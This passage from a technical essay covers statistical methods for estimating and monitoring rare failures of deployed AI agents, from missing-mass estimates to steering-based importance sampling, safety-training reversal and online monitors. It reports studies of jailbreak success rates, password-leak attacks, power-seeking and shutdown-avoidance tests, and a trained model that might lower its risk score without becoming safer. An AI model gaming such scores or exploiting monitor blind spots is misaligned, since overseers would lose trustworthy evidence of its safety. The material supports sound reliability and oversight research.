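If the vendor fixed every kind of failure it has seen, only kinds it has not seen would remain. The total probability of those kinds is called the missing mass. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose each of n independent observations belongs to one kind, and kind i has probability p_i. The chance that kind i is absent from all n observations is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected missing mass is:

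sum over all kinds of p_i × (1 − p_i)^n

The chance that kind i appears exactly once is n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, s. Dividing by n gives:

expected value of s/n = sum over all kinds of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, s/n, estimates the missing mass. On average it is slightly too high, because its expected value equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations, which is slightly more than after n. The estimate requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are.

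The sum closely resembles the formula for the failure rate during repairs. Bishop and Bloomfield bound that rate by assuming a value for N, while Good and Turing's method estimates the missing mass from repetitions. But the method works only if faults can repeat. If engineers remove every fault after its first failure, every kind appears exactly once, and s/n is 1 however reliable the system has become. An operator can avoid this by continuing to log the failures that a repair prevents, such as when a new rule blocks a forbidden action.

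Software testers already use the method for fuzzing, which means automatically generating huge numbers of inputs to find security flaws. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a search for species. Each input is treated as an animal, and its species might be the path it takes through the program. Every input counts toward n, including those that cause no problem. If an input that exposed a flaw would always belong to a new species, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a flaw. The tester can therefore estimate an upper limit above zero even when no flaw has appeared.

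Many fuzzers choose new inputs based on what earlier ones discovered, which violates the assumption of independence. Böhme tested the approach on six programs using a fuzzer of this kind, for a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and still found reasonably low bias. The larger limitation is that the probabilities apply only to the fuzzer's inputs. A path that the fuzzer almost never takes could be part of a customer's daily work, and an attacker may look for it deliberately.

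Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using reports from real users instead. A developer deciding whether to release a program would divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. They present the result as a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed.

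Whether the result has that meaning depends on what n counts. Suppose the first failures at the vendor's 60 failed sites fall into nine kinds, of which four account for 55 failures and the other five appeared once each. Dividing those five by the 60 reports gives 8.3%, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. To estimate the chance that a new site will fail in its first year and that its first failure will be of a new kind, the vendor has to divide by all 1,000 sites, including the 940 that reported nothing. This gives 0.5%, or about five of the next 1,000 similar sites.

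Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas define each defect's probability as the share of users who encounter it, but their sample contains only encounters with defects. Their main simulation has 20 defects, each with a probability of 1/20, so users encounter a defect every time they use the program. Their formula would usually greatly overstate the risk to users if applied to a list of failure reports. They do warn against using public bug archives, where people tend to file each defect once, however many users it affects.

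The formula is an upper bound only on average. In the simulation with 25 observations, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true missing mass 0.277, but the estimate was at least as high as the truth in just 53% of samples. With 100 observations that share rose to 89%, but this is misleading because all 20 defects had appeared in about 89% of those samples, so the missing mass was zero and no estimate could be too low. In the other samples, at least one defect had not appeared, so the true missing mass was at least 5%. The estimate reaches 5% only when at least five defects have been seen exactly once, and the average number was less than one. The bound therefore failed in nearly every sample with an unseen defect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest using published inequalities to add a margin for sampling error.

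The estimate is least trustworthy when it is zero, which happens whenever no kind of failure has appeared exactly once. If each of the vendor's five one-off kinds had turned up at one more site, the estimate would have dropped from 0.5% to zero, even though five more failures would be little evidence that every kind had appeared. An agent that has never failed also gets an estimate of zero if its owner classifies only failures, whether it has been used ten times or ten million. For the agent that handled 100,000 invoices without an unapproved payment, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of three such payments per 100,000 invoices.

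## Estimating failures too rare to have been observed

Most of the methods so far use records of past failures or of failure-free use. Such records are little help when the tolerance is strict. If each of the vendor's sites sends the agent 1,000 requests a month, the tolerance of 0.1 failures over 11,280 site-months allows about one failure per 113 million requests.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) describes the same problem for language models that score almost perfectly on benchmarks. An operator may need to know whether a model is right 99.9% or 99.999% of the time, a hundredfold difference in failure rate, but sampling enough answers to find out is prohibitively expensive.

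Researchers have tried to get more information from each test. Some measure how close a system came to failing on each input and extrapolate to untested inputs. Others alter the system so that it fails often, then calculate how often the unaltered system would fail.

### Forecasting from near failures

A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. An input that has never led to a failure can therefore still have a failure probability, which indicates how close the system came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest input that a system will meet in deployment. Their method has four steps:

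1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test input. The analyst can run the input many times, or choose one particular bad answer and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its words.
2. Convert each probability to a risk score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln G(ψ) = a × ψ + b, where G(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
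4. Extend the line to the point where G is 1/n, with n the number of inputs expected in deployment. This gives a score of −(ln n + b) / a, which the analyst converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The largest values from a wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns, and in one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of G falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue informally that language models should follow this pattern, but this remains an assumption.

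Suppose the company with the invoice agent tests 1,000 invoices, and the riskiest has a 0.0001 probability of leading to an unapproved payment. Its score is −ln(9.21), or −2.22. Going from one invoice in 1,000 to one in a million lowers ln G by 6.91. If the slope is −5, the score rises by 6.91 / 5 = 1.38, to −0.84, so the riskiest of a million invoices would have a probability of about 0.10 of leading to an unapproved payment.

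This forecast is sensitive to the slope. Even if the true tail is straight, a slope estimated from ten points has a standard error of at least 30%. A slope of −3.5 would give a probability of 0.28, and a slope of −6.5 would give 0.04.

The threshold for "effectively stopped" depends on expected failures over all inputs, so estimating the risk of only the riskiest input is not enough. If the line in the example held for every invoice, we would expect about 1.8 unapproved payments in a million invoices. Multiplying the average probability among the 1,000 tested invoices by a million would give only about 0.2, because about 95% of the risk comes from invoices riskier than any the company tested.

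### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 hazardous substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the risk scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The errors in the table are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

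| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been much further off. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the baseline's in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system seem safer than it is.

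Most of these tests used the probability of one exact wording of an answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues ran each request 100 to 500 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also tested 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give an AI assistant, using multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the test set had led the model to prefer the bad action, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in an open-ended task.

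The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as their test sets. The vendor expects 11.3 million requests, so forecasting from a test set of 1,000 requests would mean extrapolating about ten times further.

### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyzed where the errors come from. They divide the gap between the forecast and the highest score in deployment into parts:

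forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is noise that comes from not knowing how rare the riskiest test inputs are. The highest score among 1,000 inputs might belong to a one-in-300 input or a one-in-5,000 input, but the method always treats it as about one in 1,000. On average the highest scores are rarer than the method assumes, so with ten scores the line tends to overstate how quickly risk grows. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

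The curvature term appears when the tail curves. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than a straight line as inputs get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

The occupancy term is positive when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. Estimating the missing mass could show how common such unseen kinds are, but not how risky they are.

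Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

This is a much worse record than underestimating 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues generated all the requests for a substance from a single template, so their test sets were probably less likely to miss a rare kind of input. A vendor's requests come from many customers, so they are more like the real prompts.

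### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

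A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore lets each score affect training only in the direction that would lower that score.

One experiment used a language model that had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, making the error itself roughly eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterward with a formula, reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

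The advantage was less clear for an agent that had to cross a grid with rare traps. Schwarzer and Niekum's forecastability training reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training to do the task better reduced it 15-fold. Their method did better only when they added a correction formula to both, with a 52-fold reduction against 26-fold for ordinary training.

Their first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models' ordinary replies, so they used a version that changes the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error 3.2-fold, with improvements in 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

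A model trained on a risk score may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer. The score in the password experiment covered only the first word of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its 8,064 replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

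### Importance sampling

Forecasts from near failures require measuring very small probabilities for individual inputs, which is slow. If an input fails once in 10,000 runs, there is a 95% chance that 500 runs will show no failure. Importance sampling speeds this up by drawing outputs from an altered model that fails often. Each output then gets a weight to correct for the alteration. With k sampled outputs x_i, the estimate is:

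failure probability ≈ (1/k) × sum of [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

Here p(x_i) is the probability of the output under the original model, q(x_i) is its probability under the altered model, and h(x_i) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model fails half the time, and each failing output is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002. If 500 runs produced about 250 failures, the estimate would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000.

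The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every output that the original can. Any one estimate can still be far too low if the altered model rarely produces an important kind of failure, because a sample of practical size will probably miss it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made altered models by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it runs. The vector is the model's average internal state on unsafe examples minus its average on safe ones. Strong steering makes failures common, but the outputs may become so unlike the original model's that a few of them get most of the weight in the estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues could blend the steered model with the original, or let the original finish answers that the steered model had started.

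The experiments used 313 harmful requests and five models with safety training. Estimates from 1,000 steered samples generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary samples also showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times.

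This comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates, because 10,000 ordinary samples provide little information about probabilities far below one in 10,000. One published estimate is five in a trillion.

The estimates also apply only to the exact input tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19. They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the riskiest of the rest, and report that this was reliable. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both parts, and the forecast was not tested on new kinds of request.

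A single altered model may also cover the failures poorly. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) combine samples from several altered distributions, a technique physicists call umbrella sampling. They multiply each output's probability by e^(−λφ), where φ measures the behavior of interest and λ sets how strongly to favor it. To draw samples, they repeatedly cut off the end of a text, have the model rewrite it, and accept or reject the change according to a rule. They tested the method by estimating how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. To apply it to failures, an operator would need a suitable φ, such as a risk score.

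### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting also starts from a risk score. The analyst samples many inputs and keeps the tenth with the highest scores. The next step is to generate variations of those inputs, discard any that score below the cutoff, and again keep the top tenth. This continues until some inputs fail. The failure probability is the product of the shares at each stage:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × ... × P(failure, given the last stage)

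Five stages, each with a probability of one in ten, multiply to a probability of one in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating this probability in stages takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for a direct estimate with a 10% error.

When a system has several separate ways to fail, splitting can give an inaccurate probability because the variations can get trapped near one of them, as *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) explains. If the invoice agent can fail on either misread currencies or forged approvals, a search that concentrates on currency errors may never test the approvals.

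Engineers usually design the risk score by hand, which is hard to do for a language model. Wang and colleagues instead learn it from a neural network's internal states on examples that failed and examples that did not. They first tested this on a program that reads handwritten digits, where a million direct samples per image put the true failure rate at 0.0040. The estimate using learned scores matched this almost exactly, while a conventional version of the method gave 0.0096.

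Wang and colleagues also estimated how often attackers would get a language model to break its safety rules, with an average error of 2.6%. That figure makes the method look more accurate than the test could show, because the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The failures were rare only because they multiplied the attacks' success rate, 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. When they switched to a different style of attack, the error was about 42% until they recalibrated the method with labeled examples of the new attacks. An operator whose system has never failed would have to cause failures deliberately to get such examples.

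Under certain assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that their estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. To rule out a high failure rate, an operator instead needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true value.

### Extrapolating back from a less safe model

Developers often have a version of a model from before its safety training, or can make a less safe one. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mix such a version with the safe model. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate word a number called a logit, and they combine the two models' logits:

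mixed logits = α × (safe model's logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logits)

They measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at several values of α. When the rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell in roughly a straight line as α increased. They estimate the rate for the safe model alone by extending this line to α = 1, a method they call logit-path extrapolation.

They tested it on Qwen 3 4B and a version of the same model with its tendency to refuse removed. They took requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. But the test measured only how well the method ranked the requests, and the ranking would have been the same if every estimate had been ten times too low.

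Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked the rates themselves. Their method compares a model M before safety training with the trained model N:

1. Amplify. They reverse the effect of the training and then go further, until failures are common. The probability of each word becomes proportional to p_M × (p_M / p_N)^α. In this formula, α = −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the model before training, and positive values exaggerate the difference.
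2. Locate. If α is too high, the failure rate levels off near 100% and no longer follows a straight line. To find a usable value, α*, they measure how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from those of model M. Nobody has to label any failures for this step.
3. Estimate. They run the amplified model 1,024 times and calculate the share of failures, P*. The probabilities of the failing outputs also show how quickly each would become more likely as α increases. The average of these gives the slope s, so one value of α is enough.

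The estimated failure rate at any other value β is then:

P(β) = P* × e^((β − α*) × s)

In the main example, the failure is code whose running time can leak information when it compares two secret values. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs (12%) failed. The trained model is 5.5 steps away, so a slope of 1.5, for instance, would give a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. A slope of 1.4 would give 5.5 in 100,000, so small errors in the slope matter over this distance.

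Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates of failure rates with direct measurements, some of which took hundreds of thousands of runs. The rates went down to a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. All the tests used coding tasks and versions of one model, Qwen3 8B. The vendor's threshold of one failure per 113 million requests is thousands of times lower than the lowest rate they checked.

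The study also found that extrapolation can be more accurate than importance sampling when failures take several forms. Importance sampling did better on short expressions, where the failure took only one form. With a carefully chosen altered model, its typical error was 19%, compared with 36% for extrapolation, though it needed about four times as many labeled runs. Longer functions could fail in several ways. In one task, the amplified model produced none of the faulty programs that the trained model produced. Two importance-sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low, while extrapolation was 31% too high.

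Extrapolation did not always avoid the problem. In another task, the amplified model again missed most of the faulty programs, and the extrapolated estimate was eight times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues could identify the missing forms only by comparing the results with direct measurements, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post explains how this could happen. Suppose a model uses one insult in 10 replies per million and a second insult in one per million, while the less safe version uses only the second. Mixing the models makes only the second insult more common, so the extrapolated rate is about one per million, when the true rate is 11 per million.

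### The comparison with accelerated life testing

Engineers have long had to estimate failure rates for components that should last for decades. In accelerated life testing, they raise the temperature or voltage until components fail within weeks, then estimate the lifetime in normal use with a formula for how stress speeds up failure.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The "stress" can be a small change to the prompt or a higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. Broadwater ran the same prompts many times at several temperatures and found that models with similar scores on a quick test could have substantially different failure rates. The main comparison stopped at a temperature of 0.8, to stay close to common settings, and reported a separate rate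 for each temperature, so it did not need a formula for converting rates under stress into rates in normal use.

Amplification needs a formula for extrapolating the failure rate. For many electronic components, the formula comes from chemistry, which explains how heat speeds up the reactions that damage them. No such theory supports the straight-line relationship between α and the logarithm of the failure rate, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the relationship may not hold in other settings.

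Language models have one advantage over hardware, which is that an analyst can calculate how likely a particular output is under both normal and altered conditions. This makes importance sampling possible. Engineers who test hardware at high temperatures can't calculate the probability that a particular crack would have formed at room temperature.

In both fields, a test can speed up only the failures that respond to the stress it applies. Heating a circuit board will not reveal a fault that appears only in the cold, and reversing a model's safety training may not reveal a failure unrelated to that training.

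### Inputs that nobody tested

The methods make different assumptions about inputs that are absent from the test set.

| Method | Assumption about untested inputs |
|---|---|
| Line through the highest risk scores | They come from the same distribution as the tested inputs, and their scores continue the line |
| Importance sampling and amplification | None, because the estimate covers only the tested inputs |
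| Multilevel splitting | Variations of sampled inputs can reach every important way of failing, and the sampled inputs represent real use |

A vendor could use importance sampling to measure each tested request and a line to forecast the rest. The result would then depend on the assumptions of both methods.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested what happens when deployment differs from the test set. In the password experiment, they took the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same mismatch largely corrected the error, but it required samples of the deployment prompts, which a vendor might not have in advance.

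They also prove that two sets of inputs can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ greatly in their worst cases. If one request in 500,000 is of a new and dangerous kind, the overall distribution of requests barely changes, but a million requests will contain two of them on average.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of possible inputs may be too large to search thoroughly for those that cause catastrophic behavior. It calls for ways to estimate the probability of such behavior without first finding those inputs.

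### Why the estimate is never a proven zero

A line through risk scores cannot show that failures are impossible, because it never stops rising. In the invoice example, the forecast for the riskiest of a billion invoices is 0.56, and it approaches 1 as the number of invoices grows. The formula for extrapolating from an amplified model can give an extremely small rate but never zero. The tests by Reichherzer and colleagues included only rates for which direct measurement found at least five failures, so they do not show what rate the method would give for a model that never fails.

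Importance sampling and splitting can return an estimate of exactly zero, but this may only mean that the sample contained no failures. Angell and colleagues estimated zero for one harmful request to Qwen2.5 7B and 0.14 for a reworded version of the same request.

A standard language model also gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so every answer remains possible unless the operator restricts the choice of words. To claim a failure rate of exactly zero, an operator would need a safeguard outside the model that prevents the failure, such as a program that blocks unapproved payments, and evidence that the safeguard has no faults.

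## Monitoring after the decision, and what updates do to the evidence

An operator who decides that failures have effectively stopped relies on a record that ends on the day of the decision. The system then keeps running, perhaps at more sites and with fewer people checking its work. The operator needs a way to keep testing the decision as new data arrive, and a rule for how much of the old record still counts after the system is updated.

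### Why repeated checks need a different bound

An ordinary 95% confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong if the operator calculates it once, at a time fixed in advance. Recalculating it every month adds more chances to be wrong. With ten evenly spaced checks of a growing record, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and that chance approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

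Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They allowed an ordinary bound a 10% chance of error. Its error rate stayed within that limit when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded it when they rechecked as data came in.

The rule of three is a partial exception. Suppose the vendor starts counting on a date fixed in advance and recalculates the bound, 3/E, for as long as no failure occurs. The bound can fall below the true rate λ only if the agent runs for an exposure of 3/λ without failing, which has a 5% chance of happening however often the vendor looks. This guarantee no longer holds if the vendor recalculates the bound or restarts the count after a failure.

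A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds with at most a 5% chance that any of them is ever wrong. While there are no failures, one such upper bound on a constant failure rate is:

(3 + ln(1 + E/a)) / E

Here a is an amount of exposure that the vendor chooses in advance. If a is 4,700 site-months, the bound after 4,700 site-months without a failure is one failure per 1,270 site-months, compared with one per 1,570 from the rule of three. This bound is about 23% higher, but it lets the vendor check as often as it likes. A longer version of the formula covers records that contain failures.

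An e-process does the same job for a single claim. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a series of bets. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. If the operator rejects the claim when the money reaches 20 units, the chance of ever rejecting a true claim is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

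Suppose the vendor's claim is that the failure rate is at most λ₀, its threshold of one per 113,000 site-months. It bets that the true rate is λ₁, one per 3,600, as in the slow-failing group from the discussion of follow-up. After each month, with k failures in exposure E, the update is:

new value = old value × (λ₁/λ₀)^k × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀) × E)

At 940 sites, a month without a failure multiplies the value by 0.78, and a month with one failure multiplies it by 24. If the first month has no failures, the value falls from 1 to 0.78. One failure in the second month then raises it to about 19, just below the limit of 20. A second failure at any time in the following year would take it past the limit, and the vendor would have to give up its claim.

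### Detecting a change after a long good record

An e-process that starts at installation can react slowly to later changes, because the early evidence, though correct at the time, offsets evidence of the change. After five years without a failure, the vendor's value would be about one four-millionth, and six failures in quick succession would be needed to raise it to 20.

The CUSUM method, which Page introduced in 1954, prevents this buildup by adding up the logarithms of the monthly factors and never letting the total fall below zero. For the vendor, a month with no failures subtracts 0.25 and a month with one failure adds 3.2. The total is never further from the alarm level than it was on the first day, however long the agent has run without failing.

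A higher alarm level causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise in the failure rate. At a level of 3, a single failure triggers the alarm. If the true rate is exactly at the vendor's threshold, a false alarm will occur about once every ten years. If the rate rises to one per 3,600 site-months, the alarm will take about four months on average. At a level of 5, the alarm usually requires two failures within about six months. False alarms occur about once every 200 years, but the average delay is about eight months.

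CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, which is a weaker guarantee than an e-process's limit on the chance of ever having one. The Shiryaev-Roberts method gives a similar guarantee to CUSUM, but adds up the evidence for a change over every possible starting time.

### The wait for the first failure

If the failure rate rises to r, the first failure appears after an average exposure of 1/r. No method can shorten that wait if failures are its only data. The wait has a 37% chance of being longer than average.

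For a slow-failing group with a mean of 3,600 site-months, the average wait for a failure is 300 years at one site and 3.8 months across 940 sites. Across 100,000 sites it is about a day, so a vendor with a large customer base can quickly discover a failure that a company with one agent would probably never see in its own record.

Slow reporting also does more harm in large deployments. If failure reports take two weeks to arrive, the 100,000 sites will produce about 13 more failures before the vendor hears of the first, while the 940 sites will probably produce none. Failures that the monitor misses lengthen the wait further. An operator who wants an earlier warning has to measure something that changes more often than serious failures occur.

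### Monitoring methods for deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a deployed model's error rate. They use a sample from before deployment, with known correct answers, to set an upper bound on the normal error rate. Their test also needs correct answers for at least some deployed cases, though these may arrive late. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence sequence for the average error rate since deployment exceeds that upper bound by more than a stated tolerance.

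This ignores harmless distribution shifts (changes in the inputs). It can be hard to guess which shifts are harmful. In one experiment with handwritten digits, moving the digits within the image looked to a person like the mildest change, but it reduced the model's accuracy the most.

Because the test uses an average since deployment, a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the error rate is 1% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 11%, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every point in time. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that its own method's expected delay in detecting a shift is shorter the more the shift raises the model's average loss.

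Correct answers are often expensive to obtain. Zhang, Cai and colleagues reduce the number needed by combining a few human labels with many from an AI judge (*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, 2026). Suppose the judge finds errors in 2% of 10,000 outputs. In a separate sample of 500, the judge finds errors in 2.2% and human reviewers find them in 3%. The judge's rate in that sample is 0.8 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 outputs is 2.8%. The guarantee against false alarms requires correct human labels but not an accurate judge.

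WATCH, the system by Prinster and colleagues, bets on how unusual each new error is. For each new case, it calculates p, the share of the model's errors that are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A bet on small values multiplies the money by 1.4 when p is 0.1 and by 0.6 when p is 0.9. To avoid unnecessary alarms, WATCH adapts to mild changes in the inputs, such as a younger group of patients, by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones.

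Prinster and colleagues measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in three datasets, on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. The first two rows of the table allow a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the next two allow one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average.

| Method | Input needed | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas, sequential test | Labeled cases from before and after deployment | 475 to 813 cases |
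| WATCH and its unweighted version | Labeled cases from before and after deployment | 115 to 192 cases |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas, change detection | Labeled cases from before and after deployment | 111 to 193 cases |
| WATCH and its unweighted version, with Shiryaev-Roberts | Labeled cases from before and after deployment | 102 to 157 cases |

These delays are short because every case provides an error to measure. They would be longer in a log of rare failures, where almost every entry is a success. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 labeled cases were enough to estimate the normal error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not to check a threshold of one failure per 113 million requests.

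*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a language model's answer while it is being written. A second model scores the safety of the text so far, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. The operator sets the threshold with a labeled sample, so that the monitor stops at most a chosen share of safe answers. When it caught a wrong answer to a math problem, it did so about halfway through the answer.

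The results depended heavily on the second model. A model trained to spot harmful text word by word caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset, but a general safety model caught fewer than 80% in another. Using the first model's own confidence in its words as the score would avoid running a second model. On math problems, with a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, this score caught about half of the wrong answers, while a dedicated checker caught more than 90%.

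This monitor can stop a bad answer, but it cannot easily show whether failures have returned. If the vendor's 940 sites send 940,000 requests a month, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 47,000 false alarms a month. The guarantee also assumes that the labeled sample resembles current use, so a change in use can invalidate the guarantee at the time the operator needs it.

### What resets the record

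After an update, a system's past performance may no longer predict its future performance, even if monitoring raises no alarm. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They would keep the old evidence but give it less weight.

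How much of an AI agent's record survives depends on what changed.

| Change | What it can affect | What may still count |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The answer to any request | Old results, if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse |
| New prompt | The answer to any request, because the model reads the prompt every time | The same |
| New or updated tool | Requests that use the tool, and later steps that rely on its output | Requests that never involve the tool, if the model's instructions are otherwise unchanged |
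| New users | The mix of requests | Failure rates for each kind of request, reweighted to the new mix |
| New operating conditions | Situations that the system has never met | The record for the old conditions only |

Under the strict rule, frequent updates make strong claims about reliability impossible. If the vendor changes the agent every month, no version accumulates more than 940 site-months, so the upper bound on its failure rate can never fall below one failure per 310 site-months, even if the agent never fails again. To claim a lower rate, the vendor would have to update less often or justify carrying evidence from one version to the next.

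### Carrying evidence across a change

Salako and colleagues describe several reasons to believe a new version is no worse than the old one. Engineers may have removed a known fault, or added an independent safety monitor that can only prevent failures. The old record may also come from tests that were deliberately harder than real use. Each reason leaves some doubt. Repairs, for example, sometimes introduce new faults, so the operator's confidence should reflect how often similar changes have made a system worse.

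*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. In its example, a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter will now drive there in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are hazardous, compared with 14% in winter. The goal is to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

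After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off even with more winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. Such a limit is reasonable because winter driving is poor evidence about summer if summer is the more dangerous season.

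But the reported figures seem too high for the beliefs as stated. The following prior satisfies all of them:

| Probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
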